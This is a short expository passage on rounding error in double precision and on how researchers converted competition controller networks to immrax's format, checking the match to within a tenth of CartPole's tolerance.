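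In double precision, a single operation is off by about one part in 10¹⁶, so rounding will rarely change a verdict unless the margin is tiny or the computation amplifies the error. Mistakes in setting up a problem can cause much larger errors. To run immrax on the competition's controllers, Akinwande and colleagues wrote a program to convert the network files to immrax's format. They checked that the converted networks matched their own to within 0.0001, a tenth of the tolerance that CartPole's specification allows.
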